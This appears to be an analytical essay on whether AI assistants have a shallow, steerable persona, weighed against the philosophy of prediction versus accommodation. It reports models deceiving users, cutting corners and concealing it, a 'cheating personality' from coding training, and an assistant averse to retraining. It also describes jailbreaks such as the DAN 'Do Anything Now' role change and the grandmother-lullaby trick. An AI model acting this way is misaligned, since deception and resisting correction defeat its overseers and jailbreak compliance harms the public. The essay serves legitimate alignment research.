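# Prediction and after-the-fact explanation in the view that AI assistants have a shallow, steerable character

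## The claim that an assistant's character is shallow, and the problem it answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models. Developers first train these neural networks to predict text, then train them further to reply as a helpful assistant. The shallow-character view is the claim that an assistant's character is a thin, easily moved layer over a model that can play many characters. Researchers have used it to explain why a chatbot that turned hostile in one conversation behaves normally in the next, why adding a list of numbers to a network's internal state changes the assistant's manner, and why training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other situations.

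The view also bears on an older dispute over whether ordinary training methods will give AI systems acceptable values. Assistants that slip out of character look like evidence against the optimists, who can use the shallow-character view to explain the slips. How much credit this explanation deserves depends partly on which of these facts people who held the view expected, and which they explained only afterward.

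### Base models, personas and contexts

A base model is a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. Given the question "What's the capital of France?", it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because its training text includes lists of such questions. This example comes from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalistic account of why developers struggle to keep chatbots in character. If the question is instead laid out as a script, with a line for a user and an empty line for an assistant, the same model will supply the answer, because an answer would come next in such a script. Post-training is later training that builds on this behavior. Developers show the model sample conversations, collect ratings of its replies and adjust it toward the replies that rate well, until it dependably answers in the voice of a friendly assistant.

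A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can enact in text. The assistant that answers "Paris" is a persona, and so is the medieval bard who gives the same answer in rhyme when a user asks for a bard. Models acquire this ability by learning to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gives the example of a story about two former colleagues who want the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each of them wants and believes.

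The context is all the text a model can use to produce its next word, including the developer's instructions, the question about France and every earlier reply. Once the context contains a line of the bard's verse, another line of verse becomes more likely. Understanding AI describes the harmful form of this, in which each reply that affirms a user's false belief makes another such reply more likely. Researchers call movement away from the assistant's usual character "persona drift". Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which encouraged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife during a two-hour conversation in early 2023, looks like an early case. A context reset starts an empty conversation with the same, unchanged model.

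Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes the context. They differ depending on whether the bard or the assistant is answering the question about France. A researcher can average the activations for each character and subtract the bard's average from the assistant's to get a vector that points from bard to assistant. Adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs is called activation steering.

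### Four claims under one name

People who talk of an assistant's shallow character are usually making four claims at once:

1. A model learns to enact many characters in pre-training, the first phase, in which it only predicts text.
2. Post-training picks out one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it.
3. The model's hold on that character is weak.
4. Cheap interventions move the model away from the character, and equally cheap ones move it back.

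Marks and colleagues state the first two claims, but claim no originality for them and cite earlier work going back to 2022. Neither claim implies that the assistant is unstable. A reader could accept both and still think that post-training fixes the chosen character as firmly as upbringing fixes a person's.

The case that post-training holds a model only weakly to its assistant character rests on other work, chiefly *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026). They had three openly available models play several hundred roles and found that the main dimension along which the activations varied ran from ghosts and bards at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default assistant near the consultants' end. The one base model they also examined had nearly identical dimensions, which suggests that post-training placed the assistant among characters the model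 could already represent. They concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to that place. The models stayed there during ordinary conversations about coding but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about the model's own nature. The three models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

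Similar evidence shows that the character can be moved in both directions. Lu and colleagues could push a model toward other identities by steering one way and reinforce helpful, harmless behaviour by steering the other. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported the same two-way control over emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. It also found that a small amount of further training could undo the misalignment. How easily the character shifts depends on the method, however. *Persona corruption and role miscasting*, a study of emergent misalignment, notes that manipulating a model through its context has become less effective, while retraining it on a small set of examples still shifts the assistant.

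### Two things "shallow" can mean

The word "shallow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a character is easy to change, or that it is little more than a manner of speaking, with no values behind it.

Understanding AI's account describes the character as shallow in both senses, empty and unstable. The instructions for the first version of ChatGPT called its character simply "Assistant", and an actor hired to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI would not have known whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. The writer nostalgebraist described this emptiness as a "void" at the centre of the part. The article turns to instability when it discusses users who became delusional after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and suggests that the model's connection to the assistant character was too weak.

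How detailed a character is and how stable it is can vary independently. A telephone menu has an empty character that no caller can change, while an actor can drop a richly written part in a second. Lu and colleagues treat persona construction and persona stabilisation as separate jobs, and warn that construction is wasted without stabilisation. Anthropic fills out Claude's character by training it on a detailed description of its values, but such training need not make a model stay in character.

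Marks and colleagues reject the idea of an empty assistant. On their account, the assistant has preferences, goals and values in roughly the way a character in a novel does, and one can predict its conduct from them. For example, an assistant averse to answering harmful requests will probably also be averse to retraining that would make it comply. The shallow-character view is compatible with all of this because it is a claim about how easily the character can be changed. An optimist needs the assistant to have values, since an empty character would have nothing good in it to restore.

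### Alignment by default and its anomaly

Alignment by default is the thesis that ordinary training methods will probably produce AI with acceptable values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), written before today's chatbots, John Wentworth considered whether a powerful enough learner, trained only to model its data, would pick up human values along the way. He put the chance of getting aligned AI like this at about 10%. Later optimists are far more confident because they can cite language models as evidence. According to their critics, they argue that these models already reason well about morals, that human values pervade the text the models learn from, and that such values are "natural abstractions", concepts that any sufficiently capable learner will converge on. They conclude that alignment should be fairly easy and get easier as models grow.

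*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, by Jérémy Andréoletti, is the most direct attack on this that draws on how actual assistants behave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Andréoletti considers only flagrant cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe, to rule out the usual excuses. No one who rated replies during training marked a recipe for sarin as a good answer, so the training signal was correct. A model trained on most of the internet has ample information that such help is wrong. Developers have strong commercial and legal reasons to fix the problem. The rule, roughly "don't help people cause obvious serious harm", is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced. Andréoletti argues that if alignment by default works anywhere, it should work in these cases.

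Yet the tricks that defeat it are often silly. Users have translated the request into Zulu, put it in the past tense, encoded it, embedded it in a data file, or told the model that it was now DAN, an AI that can "Do Anything Now". When developers patch one trick, users find another. Andréoletti attributes this to inner misalignment, in which training instills a narrower rule that matches the intended one on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

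In the discussion under the post, Andréoletti split alignment by default into two claims. The first is that it is easy to train a persona to be aligned. The second is that it is easy to make this persona very dominant, perhaps the only one a model ever expresses in practice, even under realistic attacks. Unstable assistants are strong evidence against the second claim but, in Andréoletti's estimate, only weak evidence against the first.

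Some optimists do not claim that an assistant's character stays dominant under attack. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 defence of the thesis, sets adversarial use aside as a serious but different problem. DAN would then no longer count as an anomaly for the thesis, but persona drift still would, because in the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, assistants lost their character with users who were distressed and were not attacking them.

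According to Understanding AI, developers can now mostly defend against casual users who ask a model to play someone else, though experts still regularly break new systems. Andréoletti anticipates this point, arguing that fixing jailbreaks after years of trial and error would be at most weak evidence that alignment was easy to begin with.

### From T1 to T2

Call the original optimistic position T1 and the amended one T2.

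**T1.** Ordinary training yields a reliably good assistant.

**T2.** Ordinary training produces a good assistant, but this assistant is one weakly held character among many. Its failures are shifts to other characters, and suitable interventions reverse these shifts.

The step from one to the other appears almost in full in a comment on Andréoletti's post. The commenter argued that when a prompt summons DAN, DAN answers in place of the helpful assistant, which has not itself turned bad. On this view, alignment is a property of agents and the personas are the agents, so asking whether a language model as such is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. Andréoletti replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe, whoever is answering. The commenter agreed that the claim of dominance is "rather false", especially under attack, and pointed to *The Assistant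 Axis* as progress toward repairing it.

Several predictions follow from T2 but not from T1, because T1 has no account of failure that would imply them. If failures are shifts between characters learned from human text, then a failing assistant should resemble a recognizable kind of person, such as a villain or a flattering friend, and its bad traits should appear together, as they do in people. Its activations should change along with its behaviour. If the context caused the shift, resetting the context should undo it. If retraining caused the shift, it should persist after a reset, but a little counter-training should help.

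An optimist who adopts T2 can still claim that good character is easy to produce, but has to give up the word "reliably" and, at least for now, the claim that good character is easy to secure. Under T1, a million decent conversations are good evidence about the next one. Under T2, they are evidence about the assistant's values, but they leave open whether the assistant will be the character that replies. Reversibility is also a weakness, because if a model can easily be moved back, anyone able to retrain it can just as easily move it away again.

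T2 also covers less than its wording suggests. Andréoletti's post lists eight jailbreak techniques, besides combinations of them, and the commenter counted three as changes of persona: DAN, long runs of fake examples in which the model complies, and gradual escalation over many turns. For others, the commenter had to assume that the assistant is still itself but gullible, as when a user tricks it by claiming that a late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. Another participant objected that many jailbreaks involve no deception, and that some are strings of gibberish. The commenter did not know how common each type was and suggested that existing collections of jailbreaks could settle it. Until someone counts, "some of its failures are shifts to other characters" is a safer claim than "its failures are shifts to other characters". With the stronger wording, people may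 also be tempted to describe almost any odd output as the work of some odd character, and a theory used that way would rule nothing out.

### Who actually gives this answer

One might expect T2 to be the standard defence among prominent optimists. Mostly it isn't.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who previously worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, holds a view much closer to T1. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that models learn good and bad from pre-training and that further training quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a state they tend to return to. Garriga-Alonso even asserts that it is "really difficult" to make a model dishonest or evil by prompting, which is close to the opposite of saying that its character has a weak hold. On this account, jailbreaks confuse a model about how to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness, without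 turning it evil or bringing out another character. Garriga-Alonso expects the confusion to fade as models improve, but the research cited in the post gives this little support, since larger models without explicit safety training were not consistently harder to jailbreak.

According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 survey of the debate, Garriga-Alonso left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He says there that he finds alignment easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He did discuss personas in his exchange with Evan Hubinger, a critic of the optimistic case, arguing that bad ones come from human text, so they will have roughly human ability and will misbehave in ways people can check. This argument borrows the idea that models learn many characters, but it does not explain away an unstable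 assistant.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency who writes as davidad, comes closer to the shallow-character reply, which he applies to one kind of failure. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He believes that recent models have grasped a natural abstraction of Good. In *Dialogue*, a debate with the sceptic Gabriel Alfour, he had to reconcile this belief with the fact that models deceive their users. He conceded that they do not robustly embody the Good, and explained this partly by saying that reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewards a model for results, brings out a "cheating personality".

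His main argument is different. In a second conversation, which Vals and davidad published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he distinguished between having learned the Good, acting on it by default, and acting on it robustly under attack. He claims only that models are in the right "basin", meaning that if they reflected on and improved themselves, they would more likely than not converge on the Good. The present assistant's instability matters less to him because he expects later development to remove it, an expectation that is not part of T2.

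The Cosmos Institute essay is the published defence closest to T2. It argues that post-training selects among dispositions already supplied by pre-training, and that a small amount of hostile retraining can undo this selection. It offers the reassurance that the remaining model still represents human norms, even if it no longer acts within them. When Anthropic's Mythos model cut corners and concealed it, the essay attributed this to habits of people under pressure, which the model had absorbed from their writing. The essay does not claim that such failures are reversible changes of character. The two observations it offers as possible refutations would not test that claim, since both concern how much pre-training on human text contributes to alignment.

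Other optimists' arguments don't involve personas. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* bases its modest optimism on the possibility that the first economically transformative systems will be rather dumb in many ways.

Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, accepts more of the shallow-character view than most of the optimists do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls current models "pretty well aligned" and says that light reinforcement learning mostly brings out a persona the base model already had. This worries him. He argues that the bad personas so far have been easy to spot because they state their bad reasoning openly, but that as models grow more capable, training will favour personas modelled on a real superintelligence, which could hide much better, over those modelled on science fiction. He had given that danger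 a 10–15% chance of proving catastrophic. He gave 20–25% to the danger that enough training on long real-world tasks builds a coherent agent with its own goals, instead of a persona drawn from the base model. T2 would then no longer describe the system, and there would be no reason to expect a reset or a steering vector to bring the old assistant back.

T2 is therefore largely a reconstruction. Few optimists state all of it, and its parts come from different people who disagree about the conclusion. Even the commenter who came closest to stating all of it was hardly defending alignment by default, since they began by telling Andréoletti, "So largely, I agree."

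## How philosophers of science tell prediction from accommodation

An optimist who moves from T1 to T2 amends a theory after facts have gone against it. Scientists often do the same, and some of their greatest successes began that way, so an amendment should be judged by whether it improves the theory or only shields it from counterevidence. Philosophers usually contrast prediction with accommodation, which means explaining either a fact that people already knew or one that the theorist built the theory to fit. These two definitions don't always cover the same facts, and much of the dispute comes from that.

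### Lakatos on repairing a theory

The best-known account of theory repair comes from Imre Lakatos's essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). It starts from the logical point that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. To derive the position of Uranus, for example, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, a list of the other planets and their masses, and some optics to connect the sky with what appears in the telescope. If Uranus turns up in the wrong place, at least one of these is false, but the astronomer can choose which to blame and can always keep Newton's laws.

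Lakatos thought such stubbornness was often reasonable. He described a research programme as having a hard core of claims that its members have decided to keep, and a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they adjust instead. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravitation belonged to the hard core and the list of planets to the protective belt. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and used the error to infer another planet that would explain it. Astronomers looked for the planet and found Neptune.

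Lakatos required a repair like this one to preserve whatever the old theory got right. The change is theoretically progressive if the new theory also has excess content, meaning it predicts some new and unexpected fact. It is empirically progressive if observation then confirms some of that content. A change that fails either test is degenerating. The Neptune repair passes both, since the amended theory implied a planet that anyone with a good telescope could look for, and astronomers found it.

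Lakatos required the new facts a theory predicts to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white will predict more white swans, but Lakatos gave no credit for that. He required every repair to a theory to add content, but he required the new predictions to be confirmed only now and then. He also thought that scientists have an objective reason to abandon a degenerating programme only when a rival explains its successes and goes on to do better.

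### Three ways for a repair to be ad hoc

Lakatos distinguished three senses in which a repair can be ad hoc. His colleague Elie Zahar restated them in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Zahar's version.

In the first sense, a repair is ad hoc if it has no new testable consequences. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, uses the example of a creationist who, following Philip Gosse, holds that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. The amended theory fits every fossil found so far but does not predict where new ones will be found.

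In the second sense, a repair is ad hoc if it has new consequences but observation has confirmed none of them, either because they proved false or because nobody has tested them yet. This verdict can change. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and his followers blamed impure samples. In the 1880s William Crookes defended the idea with definite new theories about how elements might be separated, but they were false. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school showed that substances which behave identically in every chemical reaction can still differ in weight, and that only physical methods separate them. Prout's idea then became a cornerstone of atomic theory, although a critic in 1890 would have been right to call the programme ad hoc.

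Zahar's third sense covers repairs that do not follow the programme's heuristic, its plan for what to work on next. Newton had such a plan. He began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun, then let both move about their common centre of gravity, then added more planets, then gave them size and spin. He knew that the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. Adding an accurate tide table to a theory of heredity would also give the theory new consequences that can be confirmed, but the table has nothing to do with heredity. Lakatos needed the third sense to exclude such additions, which pass his other tests. It is also the hardest sense to apply, because people have to judge what a programme's guiding idea is, and the programme's supporters and opponents will judge differently.

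### Mercury and the three kinds of novelty

The distinction between prediction and accommodation depends on what counts as a new fact. The standard test case is the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, shifts a little with each orbit, by more than Newtonian astronomers could explain. They had known about the discrepancy for decades when Einstein proposed general relativity, which gives the right figure.

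If novelty is temporal, so that a fact is new only if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed, then Einstein gets no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which few people can accept. Worrall asks why the date of a measurement, which may be a historical accident, should affect how well it supports a theory. Lakatos himself counted a known fact as new if a theory explained it in a new way, which *On Novel Facts* describes as watering down his original demand. His example was Balmer's formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, which Niels Bohr derived long afterwards from his model of the atom. Lakatos argued that Balmer had found a regularity in spectral lines, whereas Bohr predicted one in the energy levels of electrons. But almost any theory redescribes the facts it explains, so nearly every known fact that a theory explains would count as new.

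Zahar's alternative was use-novelty, on which a fact is new for a theory if the theorist did not use it in building the theory. Mercury's orbit then counts as new for general relativity if Einstein arrived at the theory without relying on it, as Zahar and Worrall hold. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that the historians and philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour dispute this. Zahar first asked instead whether the fact belonged to the problem that the theorist was working on. That test can give a different result, because a physicist could hope all along that a theory would explain Mercury's orbit and still build the theory from other principles. The orbit would then belong to the problem even though the physicist did not use it to build the theory.

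Alan Musgrave, Lakatos's co-editor, objected to use-novelty because two scientists might reach the same theory by different routes. The same fact would then support the theory for one scientist but not for the other. He preferred rival-relative novelty, which counts a fact as new for a theory if the best competing theory does not also imply it. Mercury's orbit passes this test too, because the versions of classical physics that existed in Einstein's day got the figure wrong. Robert Dicke and others later constructed a version that gets it right.

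Worrall's case against Musgrave uses a different phenomenon, the precession of the equinoxes, which Newton's theory and Einstein's explain equally well. On Musgrave's criterion, the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein had published, although neither Newton's theory nor the precession had changed. This seems decisive against the criterion as an account of what supports a theory, but not as a way of choosing between theories, because a fact that two theories both imply without special adjustment is no reason to prefer one of them.

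### Whether prediction matters at all

Some philosophers think the search for the right kind of novelty was misguided. The Victorian polymath William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. If the data then fit it, the hypothesis is supported by both the data and that earlier reason, and onlookers wrongly credit the extra support to the timing. On this view, a hypothesis that was a pure guess gets no extra support from having been proposed before the data were seen.

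Colin Howson, who measured support by how much evidence changes probabilities, made the same point more formally. Suppose two rival theories start out equally probable. One implies a particular result outright. The other has an adjustable constant with ten equally likely settings, only one of which gives the result. After the observation, its defenders adopt that setting, and both theories fit. But the adjusted version started with only a tenth of its rival's probability, and because both imply the result, the observation leaves the ratio at ten to one. Accommodation is penalized here, but the calculation doesn't depend on when the result was observed.

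The most persuasive reply is a thought experiment in Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). In one version, a subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. In the other, the subject writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out as written. Both subjects make the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first version and close to certainty in the second.

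Maher's explanation is that the second subject has shown signs of having a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, or about one in 6 × 10^29. Even an observer who initially put the odds against any such method at a trillion to one would have to accept that the subject has one. Maher also showed that prediction ordinarily has no advantage if the observer is already sure that the method is reliable, or already sure that it is random, because the observer then learns nothing about the method from the run of successes.

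Maher thought chemistry supplied a real example. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev published a periodic table of 62 elements and described three that nobody had yet found. After chemists discovered the first two, gallium and scandium, they became much more confident about the third, germanium. The Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal in 1882, four years before germanium was discovered. Maher concluded that it mattered to chemists that Mendeleyev had predicted the first two, because adding two elements to 62 was too small a change to explain their increased confidence. Douglas and Magnus, however, think it is uncertain how much the new elements persuaded chemists and how much the table's orderly treatment of known elements did.

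Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Because anyone can see that pattern, someone who has only watched the tosses can forecast the next one about as credibly as someone who predicted them all in advance. Worrall discussed both cases in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) and argued that Maher had found no scientifically significant role for the order in which theory and evidence appear.

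Mill and Keynes were right that a theory gains no support merely from having come before the evidence. But knowing that it came first can still help an onlooker, who often cannot inspect the theorist's reasons or see how many versions the theorist discarded. To that onlooker, a correct prediction is evidence that the reasons were good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this position weak predictivism, and several of prediction's critics concede it or come close.

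### What fitted data can support

Popper and Lakatos went further than Whewell and held that a theory gets no support from facts it was built to fit. Ronald Giere gave the usual argument, that such facts could never have refuted the theory. Howson replied with the example of an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. A statistician draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, gets 300 black, and infers that between 27 and 33 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data plainly support this hypothesis, even though it was built to fit them.

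Mayo (2014) holds that the severity of a test should decide whether scientists may use the same data both to build a hypothesis and to support it. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Her simplest example is the average exam score in her logic class. Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students always produces a hypothesis that fits, but the scores still support it because it would not have fitted if it were false. The fit would be worthless only if it were guaranteed even for a false hypothesis. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were bound to correlate by chance. A researcher who picks those out afterwards and announces a discovery has not severely tested it.

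Howson's urn refutes the claim that fitted data never give support. Worrall accepts this but argues that the support is limited. A nineteenth-century physicist who already believes that light is a wave might want to know the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The physicist shines the light through two slits a distance *d* apart onto a screen at distance *D*, measures the distance *X* from the central bright fringe to the next, and calculates the wavelength as *dX*/√(*X*² + *D*²). If light is a wave, the fringes are excellent evidence for that wavelength. They are no evidence that light is a wave, because the physicist assumed that to calculate the wavelength. Likewise, fossils may help a convinced creationist choose between versions of creationism, but they don't support creationism itself. In the urn example, the draws support an estimate of the proportion but not the assumption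 that the proportion is fixed.

On Worrall's account, evidence can support a general theory in two ways. First, a version of the theory fitted to one set of data may correctly predict something else. For example, the wavelength from the two-slit experiment can be used to predict the fringes from a single slit, and the corrected list of planets led to Neptune. Second, a fact may follow from the theory's core idea with only natural additional assumptions. Mars periodically appears to stop and move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, had to add a smaller circle to the planet's orbit to produce this effect. Copernicus could explain it without that device, because in his theory the earth overtakes Mars on the inside. Worrall counts the backward motion as a genuine prediction of Copernicus's theory, even though astronomers had observed it for centuries.

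This also answers Musgrave's complaint about two scientists and two routes. The test is whether anyone *needed* the fact to construct the theory, and we can settle that by examining the theory, without knowing what the theorist was thinking. The weak spot is the word "natural". Worrall shows that one could block the Copernican prediction by having Mars perform a cancelling loop whenever the earth passes, and everyone will agree that this is plainly unnatural. When a theory's supporters have stated it only loosely, people may not agree on which assumptions are natural, and an assumption can come to seem natural once people know the answer it has to give.

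### Overfitting

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) argues that accommodation can lead to overfitting. Real measurements contain error. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but it then follows the errors as well as the underlying pattern, and it will forecast new points badly. Statisticians therefore penalize models for extra parameters. One standard estimate of how well a model will predict is log Pr(data | *L*) − *k*, where *L* is the version of the model that fits best and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Adding a parameter raises this estimate only if it increases the first term by more than 1.

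They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before forming hers. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's is no better. If the theories differ but an outsider can calculate the score for each, the scores are enough to compare them, and knowing that Penny made a prediction adds nothing. Penny's success counts in her favour when the outsider does not know what the theories are or how she and Annie arrived at them, because an overfitted theory would probably have predicted the second part of the data badly.

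Douglas and Magnus say that working scientists are always short of information in this way, so the advantage that vanishes under ideal conditions usually remains in practice. They also note that the argument concerns the step from measurements to patterns, such as the true width of a desk, and not the step from patterns to theories. A theory stated in ordinary prose has no *k* to count, but it can have a similar problem. When defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, learned that some things gain weight when they burn, they gave phlogiston negative weight. Peter Lipton called this fudging and argued that scientists are poor judges of when they are doing it.

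Dellsén (2021), however, argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. This is a reason to examine the experiments behind a successful prediction carefully, but it does not weaken the case against overfitting.

### Four questions for a claimed success

1. *Was it stated before the observation?* The answer requires a dated text, definite enough that it could have turned out wrong. A remark that something might happen is not yet a prediction that it will. A yes rules out tailoring to the result, but it may earn little else, as with the second white swan.

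2. *Was the observation used to build the theory?* Where the record is silent, one can ask with Worrall whether the theory could have been reached without it. Douglas and Magnus suggest a rule for doubtful cases, which is to presume accommodation and then ask how much support the fact gives on that basis. The answer need not be none.

3. *Would a rival have expected it?* This has to be asked of the best rival available, in its strongest version. If the rival would have expected the same result, the success may still support the theory, but it gives no reason to prefer it.

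4. *Would the opposite result have counted against the theory?* Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain any conceivable behaviour, so that no behaviour was evidence for them. Worrall has a purer specimen in Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a piece of Jupiter had repeatedly swept close to the earth and caused the disasters of the Old Testament. Other literate peoples should have recorded such events. Where they had, Velikovsky claimed confirmation, and where they had not, he diagnosed collective amnesia brought on by the catastrophe. He identified the peoples who had suffered from it by checking which of them had no records.

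## 2022 and 2023: what the early accounts of model character put in writing

Finding out what the shallow-character view predicted requires dated texts. The most important early ones appeared between September 2022 and December 2023. Several of them are about base models and say little about assistants, so it helps to check which kind of model each one describes.

### Three accounts of base models

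The writer known as janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out (Scott Alexander, *Janus' simulators*, 2023). Janus compared a model trained to predict text with the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and nobody judges from either result whether physics has mastered the course. Janus argued that OpenAI's GPT-3 could likewise write characters with opposite aims without having any of those aims itself. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters "simulacra".

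The theory ruled out two behaviours that GPT-3 should show if it were an agent that wanted to predict well: writing text that is easy to continue, and resisting shutdown. Janus thought both very unlikely, because training never rewards a base model for the consequences of its output. Janus made no forecast about trained assistants. The essay lists as a question for later work how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that uses people's ratings, would change a model.

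*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, December 2022) made a claim that is easier to test. While predicting text, a model sometimes infers a rough representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and this representation shapes what the model writes next. The claim would be false if changing the representation left the text unchanged.

Andreas tested it on an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without telling it who wrote which. Andreas could then identify the type of author from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. Andreas also averaged the internal states for articles by the first type of author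 and started the network from that average. The network produced propositions from that type of author's set 89% of the time.

Apart from the new encyclopedia experiment, Andreas's evidence came from earlier studies, whose results Andreas explained after the fact. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. By fixing its value, they could make the network write praise or complaints. Other researchers had asked models questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. The models answered truthfully 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Andreas warned that all these results concerned narrow aspects of a writer's state of mind, and did not address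 whether post-training would preserve them.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds state in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (May 2023) that their focus is the base model. A chatbot built on one starts from a hidden script with a brief description of the assistant. As the conversation grows, it can add to that description or overwrite it, so a user may lead the chatbot into a very different role without meaning to. This describes persona drift well, but Shanahan and colleagues used it to explain how Bing had behaved three months earlier.

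Shanahan and colleagues also proposed a test. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays twenty questions, gives up and asks for the answer, then has the chatbot generate that last reply again. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues expected the chatbot sometimes to name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because the model keeps many possibilities open without committing to one. They thought the same was true of its character. They also pointed out that a chatbot could get around the test by noting the object down in a hidden monologue.

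They also claimed, more broadly, that a model has no true self behind the roles it plays, so a jailbroken chatbot's threats do not reveal underlying aims. Evidence that a base model pursued the same aims in all its roles would contradict this claim.

### What it took to cover assistants

Using a theory of base models to predict how ChatGPT or Claude will behave requires a further assumption about what post-training does. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed one in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (19 January 2023) and called it the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that a model is still predicting text after RLHF, much as if a prompt had told it to predict only text that raters would like. They worried that RLHF might instead turn the model into an agent that seeks high reward, possibly by deception. They called their hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

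Part of the case for it was a theorem by Korbak and colleagues. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. If such training reaches its optimum, the probability of a reply *x* is proportional to

*p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*),

where *p*(*x*) is the base model's probability for the reply, *r*(*x*) is its reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the base model is a hundred times more likely to give a rude reply than a polite one, the polite reply earns seven points more, and *β* is 1. Training multiplies the odds by *e*⁷, or about 1,100, so the trained model prefers the polite reply by about eleven to one. The rude reply has become much rarer, but no finite reward can make it impossible.

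The formula therefore allows other characters to survive post-training, as the shallow-character view requires. But with a larger reward or a smaller penalty, it gives an assistant that almost never slips into them.

The models people actually train also differ from those the theorem describes. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis on training methods, distinguishes the result about the limit of training from the stronger claim that RLHF models in practice are best seen as conditioned predictors. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that RLHF models often settle on one well-rated way of answering and stop producing others that are just as good, which a model that had merely updated on the ratings would not do. They also discussed an earlier experiment suggesting that larger models do better after RLHF mainly because they start from a better base. They said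 that their hypothesis would predict this, but that rival hypotheses probably would too.

Their most useful remark about assistants was a warning that ratings do not determine which character training selects. A model trained to be helpful might end up predicting a very helpful AI or "an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn high ratings. This is a weak forecast because it is consistent with either outcome.

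Alexander extended the view more confidently. He held that ChatGPT is still a simulator, but that training has fixed it in one role, so that it consistently plays a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. One of the first people to apply the theory to assistants therefore expected a stable character, and persona drift counts against his version of it.

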